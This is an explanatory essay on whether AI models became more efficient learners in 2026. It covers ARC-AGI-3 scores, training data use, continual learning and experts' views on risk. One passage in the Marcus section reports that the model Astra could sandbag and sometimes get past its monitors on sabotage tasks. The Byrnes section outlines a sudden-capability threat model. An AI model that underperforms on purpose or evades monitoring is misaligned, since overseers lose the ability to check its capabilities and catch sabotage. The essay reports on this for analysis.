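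The adapter result is fairer for comparing AI with people. Human testers remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and a feature that lets a model do the same gives it no information about the games. The standard harness is better for comparing one company's model with another's. The Foundation also believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed under the standard conditions. That is reasonable to ask of an AGI, but it would be strange to impose the same handicap on human players.

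Comparing scores from different harnesses exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. OpenAI's July experiment also suggests that Sol was already a better learner than its official score indicated.

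In a more extreme case, researchers at chipmaker NVIDIA connected Claude Opus 5 to an agent system with a lasting memory and a supervisor that steps in when the agent gets stuck. They reported that the combination finished all 183 levels of the public games in 6,624 moves and scored 100%, while the Foundation had measured about 30% for Opus 5. NVIDIA warns against attributing the difference to its software, because the reasoning settings and test set-up also differed. In addition, the Foundation's figure comes from the harder semi-private set of games.

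Public-set scores are weak evidence. The Foundation released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues used a second model to rerun every game on which their first model scored below 80, and kept the better score, while the human testers had only one attempt. NVIDIA's result is more interesting than most because its engineers first built the agent to speed up code for graphics chips. They wrote a new interface for the games but kept the same underlying agent, so its success is some evidence that general-purpose memory and supervision can make a model a better learner.

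### Did training or money buy the result?

The Foundation's suspicions about the earlier tests also apply to the new one. Anyone can play the public games, and a developer could generate thousands of similar ones for a model to practice on. The hidden games differ from the public ones, which limits how much this practice can help, but a model trained on many invented games might still have learned useful habits, such as testing every control once before doing anything else. The Foundation's analysis of Astra doesn't cover what OpenAI trained it on. Three companies passed 97% within about ten weeks, but either general progress or widespread practice on similar games could explain that.

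People also bring priors to the games. Many of the testers must have played video games, and all of them had spent decades among objects that move and collide. The Foundation restricts its games to core knowledge for this reason, but it can't check how well that works for a model whose training data it hasn't seen. Astra's advantage in moves is therefore much better established than any advantage in Chollet's full sense.

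Astra also cost roughly ten times as much as human testers. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize estimates that human testers cost $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. People completed only 42% of their attempts on the public games, so each completed game cost about $35, including the $5 bonus. The true ratio is probably lower, because people would fail more often on the harder semi-private games.

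Cheaper systems already do fairly well. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a competition entry that ran for nine hours without internet access, using an open-source language model compressed to fit on a single graphics card. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. While playing, the agents learned only by writing down confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, and nobody trained the model on the test games. But Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices. Much of the skill therefore came from people who knew what kind of test the system would face, and Chollet would count that as priors.

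### Beyond the games

Astra also succeeded in an unusually predictable setting. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games are deterministic, meaning that the same move in the same situation always has the same result, and that each has a fixed goal. A player can therefore test a guess once and trust the result. A nurse learning which patients are about to get worse can't do that, because the same symptoms may lead to different outcomes, which may take days to appear. The games are also short, with a median successful human attempt of 8.1 minutes, so the comparison is weak evidence about skills that take people months to learn.

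Astra's results on broader tests were less impressive. TNW reports that it scored 61 on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. This matched the model it replaced and was five points below Claude Fable 5.1. Astra did better on long pieces of knowledge work and invented fewer facts, but did worse on a set of economically important tasks, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. The firm soon replaced that version of the index with one that used harder tasks.

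The flat score is consistent with Chollet's theory, because an index of this kind mostly measures what a model can already do. But if Astra had become a much better learner in general, we would expect it to do somewhat better on tasks that require working things out along the way, and several of those scores fell. The index is modest evidence that Astra's ability to learn games doesn't carry over evenly to other work.

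The Foundation declined to call Astra AGI. It described the model as "meaningful progress towards generalization", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, took a similar view in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The Foundation had warned when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. A skeptical reader might still suspect it of moving the goalposts, because in April it had presented its human data as proof that AGI had not arrived. The two positions are compatible because a system able to learn any human skill would have to do well at these games, but doing well at them shows only that a system can learn one kind of skill.

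Faisal reports that the Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Inventing is a different ability from learning quickly, so a model could fail the new test and still learn as efficiently as Astra does.

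## Is AI also learning more from less data in training, and keeping what it learns?

When GPT-6 Astra worked out a puzzle game in a few dozen moves, it was learning within one session. Everything it learned was stored as text, in the record of its moves, its reasoning and its notes. Its weights stayed the same, so a fresh copy of Astra without that text would have to work the game out again. Astra could learn this quickly only because OpenAI had already trained it on an enormous amount of data. A model can therefore learn efficiently within a session even if training it took vast amounts of data and it keeps nothing after the session ends.

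### Training data as priors

Chollet's formula can treat training data in two ways, depending on when the evaluator starts counting. If the evaluator starts with the finished model, whatever the model absorbed in training belongs to its priors, P. P is a share of the solution and can't exceed one, so a developer who trains on a hundred times more text adds at most one to the denominator. If the evaluator starts with the untrained network, the same text counts as experience, E, which has no upper limit.

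Suppose a finished model is tested on a game with a P of 0.3 and a GD of 0.3, and needs 0.3 units of experience to pass. Its intelligence on that game is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.3), or 0.5. If we instead measure from the untrained network, with no priors and a GD of 0.6, we also have to count the relevant experience from training. If that was 30 units, the score for the same game is 0.6/(30 + 0.3), or about 0.02, which is about 25 times lower.

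It isn't obvious which starting point is fair. The ARC Prize Foundation did not count what its human testers had learned growing up, so starting with the finished model treats humans and models alike. But few tasks may be unfamiliar to a model trained on so much text.

Some people reply that evolution gave humans a comparable head start. In his 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever thought evolution might explain why people learn to see and move so easily. But he thought language, mathematics and programming are too recent for that, so our speed at learning them suggests that we have a better way of learning. The size of the genome is another reason to doubt the reply, since all of it would fit in less than a gigabyte.

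Both counts are useful for judging risk. Counting from the finished model shows how quickly a system already in use could learn something new. Counting from the untrained network shows how much data a developer would need to build such a system, or to extend it to a field where little data exists.

### How much text people and models need

Warstadt and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that a child needs fewer than 100 million words to learn a language, roughly the number a 13-year-old has encountered. At the same pace, a 20-year-old would have encountered about 150 million words, or about 200 million tokens. An avid reader might encounter twice as many.

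Language models use far more data than people do. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists an open training recipe that used 15.5 trillion tokens, nearly 80,000 times the 20-year-old's total. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, describe the largest current models as able to take in hundreds of trillions of tokens. In 2019, GPT-2 learned mostly from a collection of about 9 billion tokens, or 45 times the 20-year-old's total. By this crude measure, models have moved further from human data use as they have improved.

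The comparison is unfair to the models in some ways. No person knows as many languages, legal systems and programming libraries as a large model does, and people also learn from what they see and touch. In addition, developers deliberately use more text than they need. A common approximation for a model's loss, meaning its average error in predicting text, shows why:

$$L = L_\infty + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

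N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to data. With the constants from Hoffmann and colleagues' *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a model with 10 billion weights and a trillion tokens reaches a loss of about 2.03. A model with 100 billion weights reaches the same loss with about 240 billion tokens, about a quarter as many. Since training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, the larger model takes about 2.4 times as much compute to train.

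The larger model also costs about ten times as much per use, so companies often prefer a smaller model trained on more text. Patel and Han say that frontier models see up to 100 times more data than would be best for the training budget alone. Part of the gap between people and models therefore comes from how companies choose to spend their money. This can't explain the whole gap, which is a factor of tens of thousands, because making the model ten times larger in this example reduces the text needed by only a factor of four.

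### Training on less data

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) tested how good a model developers could train with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing. Its main experiments used 200 million tokens, about as many as the 20-year-old has encountered. The researchers repeated the text many times, made the models larger, and used regularization, which discourages a model from memorizing its training text. They also trained several models independently and combined their predictions, a method known as ensembling.

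By extending fitted curves beyond the models they trained, the researchers estimated that, in the limit of very large models and ensembles, the combination would match a standard approach that had 5.17 times as much data. They also trained a single model, one-eighth the size of the ensemble, to imitate it, and this model kept 83% of the benefit of ensembling. When they taught an existing model from mathematical text, the usual method needed 17.5 times as much of that text as their methods did.

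This lets developers get more from scarce data, but it is less clearly a gain in Chollet's sense. Repeated passes over the same data also count as experience until the system has absorbed the information, so a model trained on one book fifty times may have as much experience as one trained once on fifty books. The distinction hardly matters to someone with only a few hundred slides from one laboratory, who can train a model on them fifty times but can't get fifty times as many slides.

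The BabyLM contests, which limit entrants to the amount of language a child encounters, support the same conclusion. In the 2023 round, the winning entries scored higher on the contest's tests of grammar and language understanding than models trained on trillions of words. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best entry in the next round learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. It also reports a strong relationship between how much computing an entry used and how well it scored. For the third round, in 2025, the organizers limited entrants to ten passes through the data, whereas children go through theirs only once.

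In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, developers can replace experience with simulation. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, used about 2,500 hours of recorded human play to train a neural network to predict what happens next in the video game Minecraft. Their agent, Dreamer 4, then practiced inside that network instead of in the game. Obtaining diamonds in Minecraft takes more than 20,000 actions, and Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do it without practicing in the real game. It used about one-hundredth as much data as an earlier OpenAI agent, but it succeeded in only a small share of its attempts. Most people would need far fewer than 2,500 hours to learn to do the same.

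All of these methods let a model learn more from each example by using more computation, so they become more practical as computing gets cheaper. But none comes close to closing a gap of tens of thousands of times.

### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) reported how well the company's models predict text after pre-training alone. The measure is log-perplexity, another name for loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". An evaluator gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to the fourth. The evaluator does this for every token in a text and averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities. A lower average means the model predicts the text better.

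According to overfeed.news' summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean the models typically gave the correct token a probability of roughly 37%, 40% and 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, or a probability of about 50%.

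The speed of the change attracted the most attention. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, or 7.1 times as fast. Nine months at the new rate would lower loss by 0.117, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. The multiple depends on how one fits the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten.

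Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, lists some doubts about the curve. OpenAI admits that its test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the old rate look too slow, but it could not have produced a sudden improvement in 2026. Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration is probably real.

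Even if it is, loss can fall for several reasons. In the equation above, it falls if a developer adds weights, adds data or finds a method that improves the constants. Only a better method could mean that a model of a given size learns more from each example. Pachocki's chart plots loss against time. Raschka would like to see the same figures plotted against training compute, which would show whether OpenAI now gets more from each unit of compute. To judge sample efficiency, we would also need to know how much text each model was trained on, how many times that text was repeated, and how much of it was code.

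A commenter on the forum LessWrong offers a less exciting explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused computing power. This fits Mowshowitz's observation that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. It also fits METR's finding, reported by Techkoll, that Anthropic's loss fell faster in 2026 too, but less distinctly, perhaps because it had kept falling while OpenAI's was almost flat. The two companies used different test data, so their loss levels aren't directly comparable.

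Loss also doesn't measure much of what models learn after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, looked for the same effect in models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with equal loss, newer ones scored higher, and their scores rose about half as fast (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) as those of the best open models overall.

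It is also puzzling that broad measures of capability show no sudden change to match the fall in loss. According to Techkoll, METR researchers tentatively suggest that models differ in how well they use the text they generate while working on a problem, and that this skill can improve independently of loss. If so, the older models improved mostly at reasoning and the newer ones mostly at prediction. Neither kind of improvement shows how many examples the models needed to achieve it.

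### What estimates of algorithmic progress count

Estimates of algorithmic progress have a similar problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) used overlapping test results to put many models on a single scale of capability. It found that the computing needed to reach a given point on that scale fell about sixfold a year. An earlier estimate, in *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025), was about 4.5-fold a year overall and less than threefold for loss alone.

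These figures measure compute efficiency. Some of the improvement may also be in sample efficiency, because the two are linked when a model trains on its data only once. If a better training method lets a model of the same size reach the same loss in half as many steps, it halves both the computing and the text used. According to the forum comment mentioned earlier, one such method, Muon, gives a gain of about twofold. More efficient arithmetic reduces the computing but not the text. We can't tell these cases apart from a single yearly multiple.

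Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also counts the filtering of training data as software progress, because it reduces the computing needed to reach a given capability. Patel and Han tried to separate the effects of data and models by training small models with every combination of yearly recipes and public data collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold, and better models 3.7-fold. The gains were mostly independent, so together they improved efficiency about 44-fold in six years, or nearly twofold a year.

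A model trained on well-chosen text learns more per token, but in Chollet's terms this is mostly an improvement in the curriculum. A student who gets a better textbook may learn faster without becoming a better student. Most of the gain that Patel and Han measured is therefore weak evidence that the models had become better at learning.

Their result may understate what better models contribute at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some innovations help only a little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. In his invented example, a method saves 10% at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ operations per run, so they would have missed most of such a gain. They also point out that filtering probably matters less for large models,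 which have room for everything in the data, and that many of the best model improvements mattered because they made large training runs possible.

### What a model keeps

People keep much of what they learn on the job. As of late 2026, leading AI systems do this mainly by writing things down. NVIDIA's game-playing agent and the competition entry that Frieder described both worked this way.

Written memory leaves the model's existing skills intact, people can read and correct it, and any copy of the model can use it immediately. But a model can read only so much text at a time, so a long record has to be shortened or searched, and a detail that seemed unimportant may be lost. Written memory also works better for facts and procedures than for skills that take practice, as Patel's example of the saxophone students illustrates.

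The alternative is to change the weights after the model has gone into use. The obstacle is an old problem called catastrophic forgetting. A model stores its knowledge across weights that many skills share, so training that improves one skill can damage others. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, measured this by teaching a model new facts and then testing it on general-knowledge questions it had been able to answer. The model's score fell by 89% after ordinary training of all the weights, and by 71% after training with LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights.

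The researchers then tried a model with a large bank of memory slots and updated only the slots that the model used much more for the new facts than for ordinary text. It learned the new facts equally well, and its score on the old questions fell by only 11%. This suggests that forgetting depends heavily on the method, though losses of 11% would still accumulate if a system had to learn something new every day.

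How much a model forgets also depends on how it is trained. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared models that learned a new task by imitating examples with models that learned it by trial and reward. When both did equally well on the new task, the models that learned by trial and reward had forgotten less. Shenfeld and colleagues propose that this is because such a model tries answers it was already likely to give, so its solution tends to stay close to its old behavior.

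These experiments cover short sequences of new facts or tasks, while an employee keeps learning for years. For now, AI systems usually acquire permanent skills that can't be written down in notes only when their developers train new versions.

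## Do the theory's proponents accept the implication?

People who stress learning efficiency mostly agree that a machine that learns as well as a person would become good at a great many things. They disagree about how fast that would happen, and more sharply about whether it would be dangerous. The 2026 results changed some of their forecasts, but there is much less evidence that those results changed anyone's mind about the danger.

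Some of these people, unlike Chollet, do not define intelligence by learning efficiency, but have argued that poor learning or poor generalization is a main weakness of AI systems. If they are right, they face the same question as Chollet once the systems improve.

### Chollet's forecasts

In June 2024 Chollet thought that nobody had found a route to AGI, a view that gave no basis for predicting when it would arrive. He told the physicist and podcast host Sean Carroll, in *François Chollet on Deep Learning and the Meaning of Intelligence*, that no existing technology would lead to AGI and that the field was stuck on an "off ramp" and needed new ideas. In his interview with Patel the same month, he estimated that OpenAI had set progress back by five to ten years, partly by drawing so many researchers into language models.

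Chollet already accepted part of the implication in 2024. He thought an efficient learner would improve much faster for the same human effort, and he thought nobody knew how to build one. He told Carroll that companies were employing thousands of people to correct language models' answers, and that each correction fixed little beyond the query it was written for. A truly intelligent system, he said, would fix the whole category of mistakes after you explained once why an answer was wrong. If a category contained 5,000 possible queries and an annotator had to correct one in ten, the language model would need 500 corrections, while the better learner would need one explanation.

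By 2025 Chollet expected AGI in about five years. OpenAI's o3 had by then passed his first test, and he accepted that it could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier language models could not. The change was notable because he had a reputation as "a bit of an AI bear", according to *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025), a Vox article reposted by QOSHE. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, he expected AGI in the early 2030s, about the same date as before or slightly later. The largest change in his outlook therefore came more than a year before Astra.

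GPT-6 Astra led Chollet to bring his AGI forecast forward again, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), a Portuguese summary of an article in The Decoder. The summary gives no new date. It reports that he said progress had been twice as fast as he expected, a remark that is easy to misread as being about AGI.

The remark was about the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, according to Chollet's explanation, which a commenter copied into kibae's *GPT-6 Astra*, a discussion thread on the forum Hacker News. When the benchmark was released, people asked Chollet when a leading model would saturate it, meaning score so close to the maximum that the test could no longer tell good models apart. He guessed about a year, depending on how heavily developers aimed at the test, but it took six months.

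Halving the six years between March 2026 and a forecast of 2032, to arrive at 2029, would be a poor way to forecast AGI because of the condition in Chollet's answer. If developers trained their models on many similar games, the early result partly reflects how badly they wanted a good score. Latent Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a digest of reactions to the launch, records that some people saw a real jump in intelligence while others saw a benchmark that had turned out to be easy to train for.

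A broader measure, Epoch AI's index of general capability, changed less. According to Latent Space, Astra scored 169 on the index, which combines many benchmarks, and the previous record was 163. Epoch judged this to be within the range its existing trend predicted. Chollet's surprise at how fast AI learned to play unfamiliar games is good evidence that this skill is hard to forecast, but weaker evidence that AI as a whole is advancing twice as fast as expected.

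Chollet wrote that the new models would "challenge the views of AI that people developed by using prior generations". Latent Space reports that he took the rise from below 1% to nearly 100% as a sign of rapid progress in what AI agents can do.

### Chollet's view of the danger

In 2024, Carroll asked Chollet whether he gave much probability to AI taking over the world. Chollet said no. He argued that AGI did not exist and that nothing then available would lead to it. Even if there were a promising route to AGI, he thought the fear would rest on misconceptions, because intelligence is just a tool and becomes a threat only if people deliberately give it goals and autonomy or use it as a weapon. He also thought it rather pointless to plan for the risks of something completely unknown.

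Chollet's first reason, that there was no path to AGI, is inconsistent with his own later forecasts of AGI in the early 2030s or sooner. His argument about goals doesn't depend on dates, so he can bring his forecast forward by several years and consistently keep his view that the technology isn't dangerous in itself. An earlier forecast therefore doesn't show that he has become worried.

One of Chollet's supporting arguments did depend on how well AI learned. Some people expect language models to speed up AI research until they invent their own successors. Chollet told Carroll that a language model couldn't invent AGI when it couldn't solve an ARC puzzle, which a four-year-old can do. He also thought it wasteful to use a machine to search for ideas, because machines were bad at it and people can come up with good ideas cheaply, while testing them costs money. Latent Space reports that in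 September 2026 Astra scored 98.5% on the first version of the ARC puzzles and 95.0% on the second.

This doesn't show that Astra can invent AGI, because solving a puzzle someone else has set is much easier than finding a new direction for a research field. Chollet has also doubted intelligence explosions for separate reasons since a 2017 essay. But in 2024 he gave AI's failure at the puzzles as a simple reason to rule the idea out, and that reason no longer works. In its analysis of Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication, the ARC Prize Foundation says it is now exploring how future benchmarks could evaluate recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI.

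Chollet said that handling AGI is something people would "start making meaningful progress on when we start having it". There is a reasonable case for this. People who tried to plan for advanced AI in 2010 could not have known that it would be a language model keeping notes in shorthand, and much of their detailed work did not apply. Safety researchers can now test real systems for deception or recklessness, which is usually more informative than guessing.

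It is hard to say when we "start having it". If that means when a system can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person, then the work begins after the system can already learn dangerous skills. If it means when AI first makes real progress toward that ability, that moment may have already come. ARC Prize describes Astra as a "noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities", which sounds like the start of such progress.

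The remark also assumes that enough time will pass between the first signs and the finished system. Chollet's experience with his own benchmark gives some reason to doubt that. He designed the games and knew their weaknesses better than almost anyone, yet he expected them to last twice as long as they did. A government that began drafting rules for such systems when the best score was below 1% would have had half a year before the score reached 100%.

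No statement by Chollet about danger since September 2026 could be found. His reported comments on Astra cover how fast it progressed, how it modeled the games and how much it cost to run. This does not show whether his view is unchanged or he has become alarmed.

### Gary Marcus

Like Chollet, Gary Marcus thinks earlier language models generalized poorly, but this never reassured him. He signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, and two months later he asked the US Senate for stronger oversight. Much of his concern was about the wide use of unreliable systems. People can do a lot of damage with a system that presents false answers as certain, even if it learns poorly.

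Marcus's response to Astra, which he labeled very tentative, moves somewhat toward accepting the implication. He had campaigned for nearly a decade for AI that builds symbolic models of the world, and he called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI system now did so. He also wrote that he felt less confident about what the system could and couldn't do and what new risks might follow, and that he doubted the world was ready.

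Marcus attributed his lost confidence to how little OpenAI had disclosed about how the system works, so he was not quite accepting that efficient learners are dangerous. He still expected the system to fail often on open-ended real-world tasks and to perform best in fields where answers can be checked. He thought the key question was how robust the new ability would prove.

But if missing world models made language models brittle, as his theory holds, then a system that builds good ones should be less brittle, and on a wider range of tasks than puzzle games. If Astra fails at ordinary work as often as its predecessors did, either its world models are confined to simple settings or a lack of world models wasn't what made its predecessors brittle.

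At the end of 2024, Marcus made a bet that would help to settle this with Miles Brundage, who used to work on AI policy at OpenAI. The bet lists ten things AI might be able to do by the end of 2027. One is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and then solve original puzzles in it. This tests skill acquisition much as ARC-AGI-3 does, except that commercial games have moving scenes, long stories and rules that are not restricted to core knowledge. When Astra came out, Marcus knew of no AI that had done any of the ten.

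He also worried that Astra was harder to monitor. Developers watch for bad behavior partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem, but this works only if the model needs to write its thinking down. According to figures collected by Latent Space, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, without any written reasoning, Astra could handle tasks that take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures also show that up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing in long simulated cyberattacks. The institute found abilities that could help a model evade monitoring, but it did not claim to have seen a successful evasion.

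According to a passage from OpenAI's safety document quoted in kibae's thread, when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being caught, and could sometimes get past the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI's researchers also described the model as better aligned than earlier ones, so these results show what it can do under instruction rather than what it tends to do. They still matter for anyone who expects efficient learners to pick up unplanned skills, because reading a model's reasoning is one of the few ways to notice such a skill while the model is learning it.

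### Critics who remain unworried

Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist and founded AMI Labs, has long complained that AI learns inefficiently. His favorite comparison is that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while no amount of recorded driving had taught a machine to do it as easily. In 2024 he wrote that before anyone worried about controlling superintelligence, someone should produce a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat.

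The year's results evidently did not change Yann LeCun's mind about extinction. A month after Astra's release, he had "zero concerns" about it, according to the headline of *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He also called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded".

LeCun can hold this position consistently. His complaint was about learning to act in the physical world, where observations are noisy and a mistake may be permanent. ARC-AGI-3 uses a grid of colored cells that changes only when the player moves. Someone who thought in 2024 that cats were the right standard could still think so after a model became good at turn-based puzzles.

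Still, he can't ultimately rely on inefficient learning for reassurance, because he is trying to fix it. His research program, which AMI Labs continues, aims at machines that learn models of the world from observation, much as young animals seem to. If he succeeds, the house-cat argument will no longer apply, and he will have to rely on his other beliefs. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that AGI would arrive gradually and not as a single event, and he has argued that builders can limit what a system is able to pursue. These claims may be right, but inefficient learning isn't evidence for either of them.

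Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, studies how people and machines form abstractions from a few examples. In a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, she and LeCun argued against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, who held that AI research poses an existential threat. She argues in part that intelligence can't be neatly separated from common sense. She thinks a machine able to outwit all of humanity would be unlikely to misunderstand what people meant by a simple request.

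Her research also suggests a way to check whether a good score reflects the kind of learning that matters. In 2025 Mitchell and several colleagues gave reasoning models a set of simple ARC-style puzzles and asked them to state the rule they had used. On puzzles presented as text, the best model's answers were about as accurate as people's, but its stated rules were more often based on surface features the designers hadn't intended, such as the numbers that stood for colors. Such a rule can give the right answer on one puzzle and fail on the next variation. Astra's notes on ARC-AGI-3 make a similar check possible, and its high scores on games with many levels suggest that most of its rules kept working on later levels, at least within a game.

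José Hernández-Orallo has worked on measuring machine intelligence since the 1990s and also writes about risk. He is harder to place on either side because he treats the relevant properties as matters of degree. In *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* (2020), John Burden and Hernández-Orallo proposed describing a system by its capability, generality and degree of control over its surroundings, and relating risk to all three. Roughly, a capable system can do difficult tasks, and a general one can do nearly every task up to some level of difficulty.

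An efficient learner's position on these scales can change as it learns. Sutskever's eager 15-year-old would be general but not very capable on the first day, and might be both after two years of study. Burden and Hernández-Orallo illustrated their proposal only with simple agents in a toy world, so it gives no estimate of how dangerous a real system is. It does explain how someone could take learning efficiency seriously as a measurement without concluding that a high score is either harmless or catastrophic. An efficient learner with little control over anything can do little damage, but its owner can quickly give it more control, for example by giving it a bank account and an internet connection.

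### Byrnes and the sudden arrival of a better learner

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, believed, much as Chollet did in 2024, that language models lacked a crucial kind of learning and that somebody would have to invent it. Chollet took this as a reason not to plan yet, but Byrnes argued in two 2025 posts, *Foom & Doom 1* and *Foom & Doom 2*, that the invention could arrive with almost no warning. "Foom" is slang for a very sudden leap in AI capability.

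Byrnes starts from the observation that human brains have changed little in tens of thousands of years, yet people went from stone tools to spacecraft without a teacher or examples to copy. He infers that the brain, and mainly the cortex, contains a fairly simple learning method that can work out entirely new subjects. He argues that language models get much of their ability by imitating what people have already worked out, and he therefore expects them to fall short of superintelligence. Since the brain's method exists, researchers will probably find something like it eventually.

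Byrnes next considers how much work would remain after that discovery. The brain runs on little energy and learns from one lifetime of experience, so he expects a similar algorithm to need far less computing than today's largest models. He also expects early versions to attract little attention outside the project, because they would be worse than language models at almost everything useful. In his view, once the method worked properly, it would already have most of what it needed to surpass people. He guesses that between zero and 30 person-years of research separate a system that seems irrelevant from a superintelligence.

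A team of 100 people could do 30 person-years of work in less than four months. The leap also doesn't require the AI to improve itself, because so little work is left to do, though self-improvement could make it even faster. On this account, governments and companies couldn't learn from each generation of systems before the next one arrives, as the usual plans for managing AI risk assume, because there would be no such series of generations.

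In the second post, Byrnes argues that such a system would be dangerous by default. Language models pick up many decent habits from the people they imitate. A brain-like system would instead choose actions for their expected results, and rewards would shape which results it pursued. Byrnes thinks nobody knows how to design rewards that would make it care about people, so he expects a capable and ruthless agent unless someone solves that problem first.

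Byrnes accepts the implication of an efficiency-based theory more fully than anyone else discussed here, but several of the numbers in his argument are guesses. The most important is the figure of 30 person-years, which comes from a judgment about how simple the brain's method is. Experience with other technologies suggests a higher figure. Language models, for example, needed years of work by thousands of people after the invention of the transformer, the design that most of them use. Byrnes could reply that much of this work was on data and hardware that a better learner wouldn't need, but nobody can check that until such a learner exists.

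The results of 2026 partly support and partly contradict Byrnes's view. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from negligible to nearly perfect in six months, which makes it more believable that a system can look unimpressive shortly before it looks superhuman. But this happened inside some of the world's largest companies, on a public leaderboard, with rivals only weeks behind, and with models that grew out of the technology Byrnes expected to fall short.

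He has a fair answer to that last point. The learning he has in mind lasts and accumulates, as a person's does over years in a new field, while Astra loses what it learned when its notes are gone. If companies also get that kind of learning from language models, the sudden discovery by a little-known team will seem much less likely. The danger he describes in the second post would remain possible whoever built the system, because it depends on what drives the system.

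### Sutskever and Patel

Sutskever said in his November 2025 interview with Patel that models generalize dramatically worse than people. He thought this explained why they did so well on tests yet had less effect on the economy than their scores would suggest. In his example, a model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when told about the second.

Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours, memorizes every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever said that models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more. In Chollet's terms, the second student is much more intelligent, because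 they achieved a similar result with far less experience.

Sutskever thought a system that learned as well as people might be five to 20 years away, which would put it between 2030 and 2045. He expected such systems to bring rapid economic growth, but he was clear that their power would make them dangerous. Enough copies of a mind that can learn every job would be extremely powerful, whatever its makers intended. He therefore wanted the first such systems to care about sentient life.

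Sutskever's company had planned to go straight to superintelligence without selling products along the way, but by November 2025 he gave more weight to releasing AI gradually, because people find it hard to imagine a powerful system they haven't seen. In the interview, he predicted that companies would become much more cautious about safety once AI began to feel powerful to the people building it. This resembles Chollet's remark that progress would come when we start having AGI. But Sutskever was already treating the problem as serious, and he saw early releases as a way to get other people to do the same.

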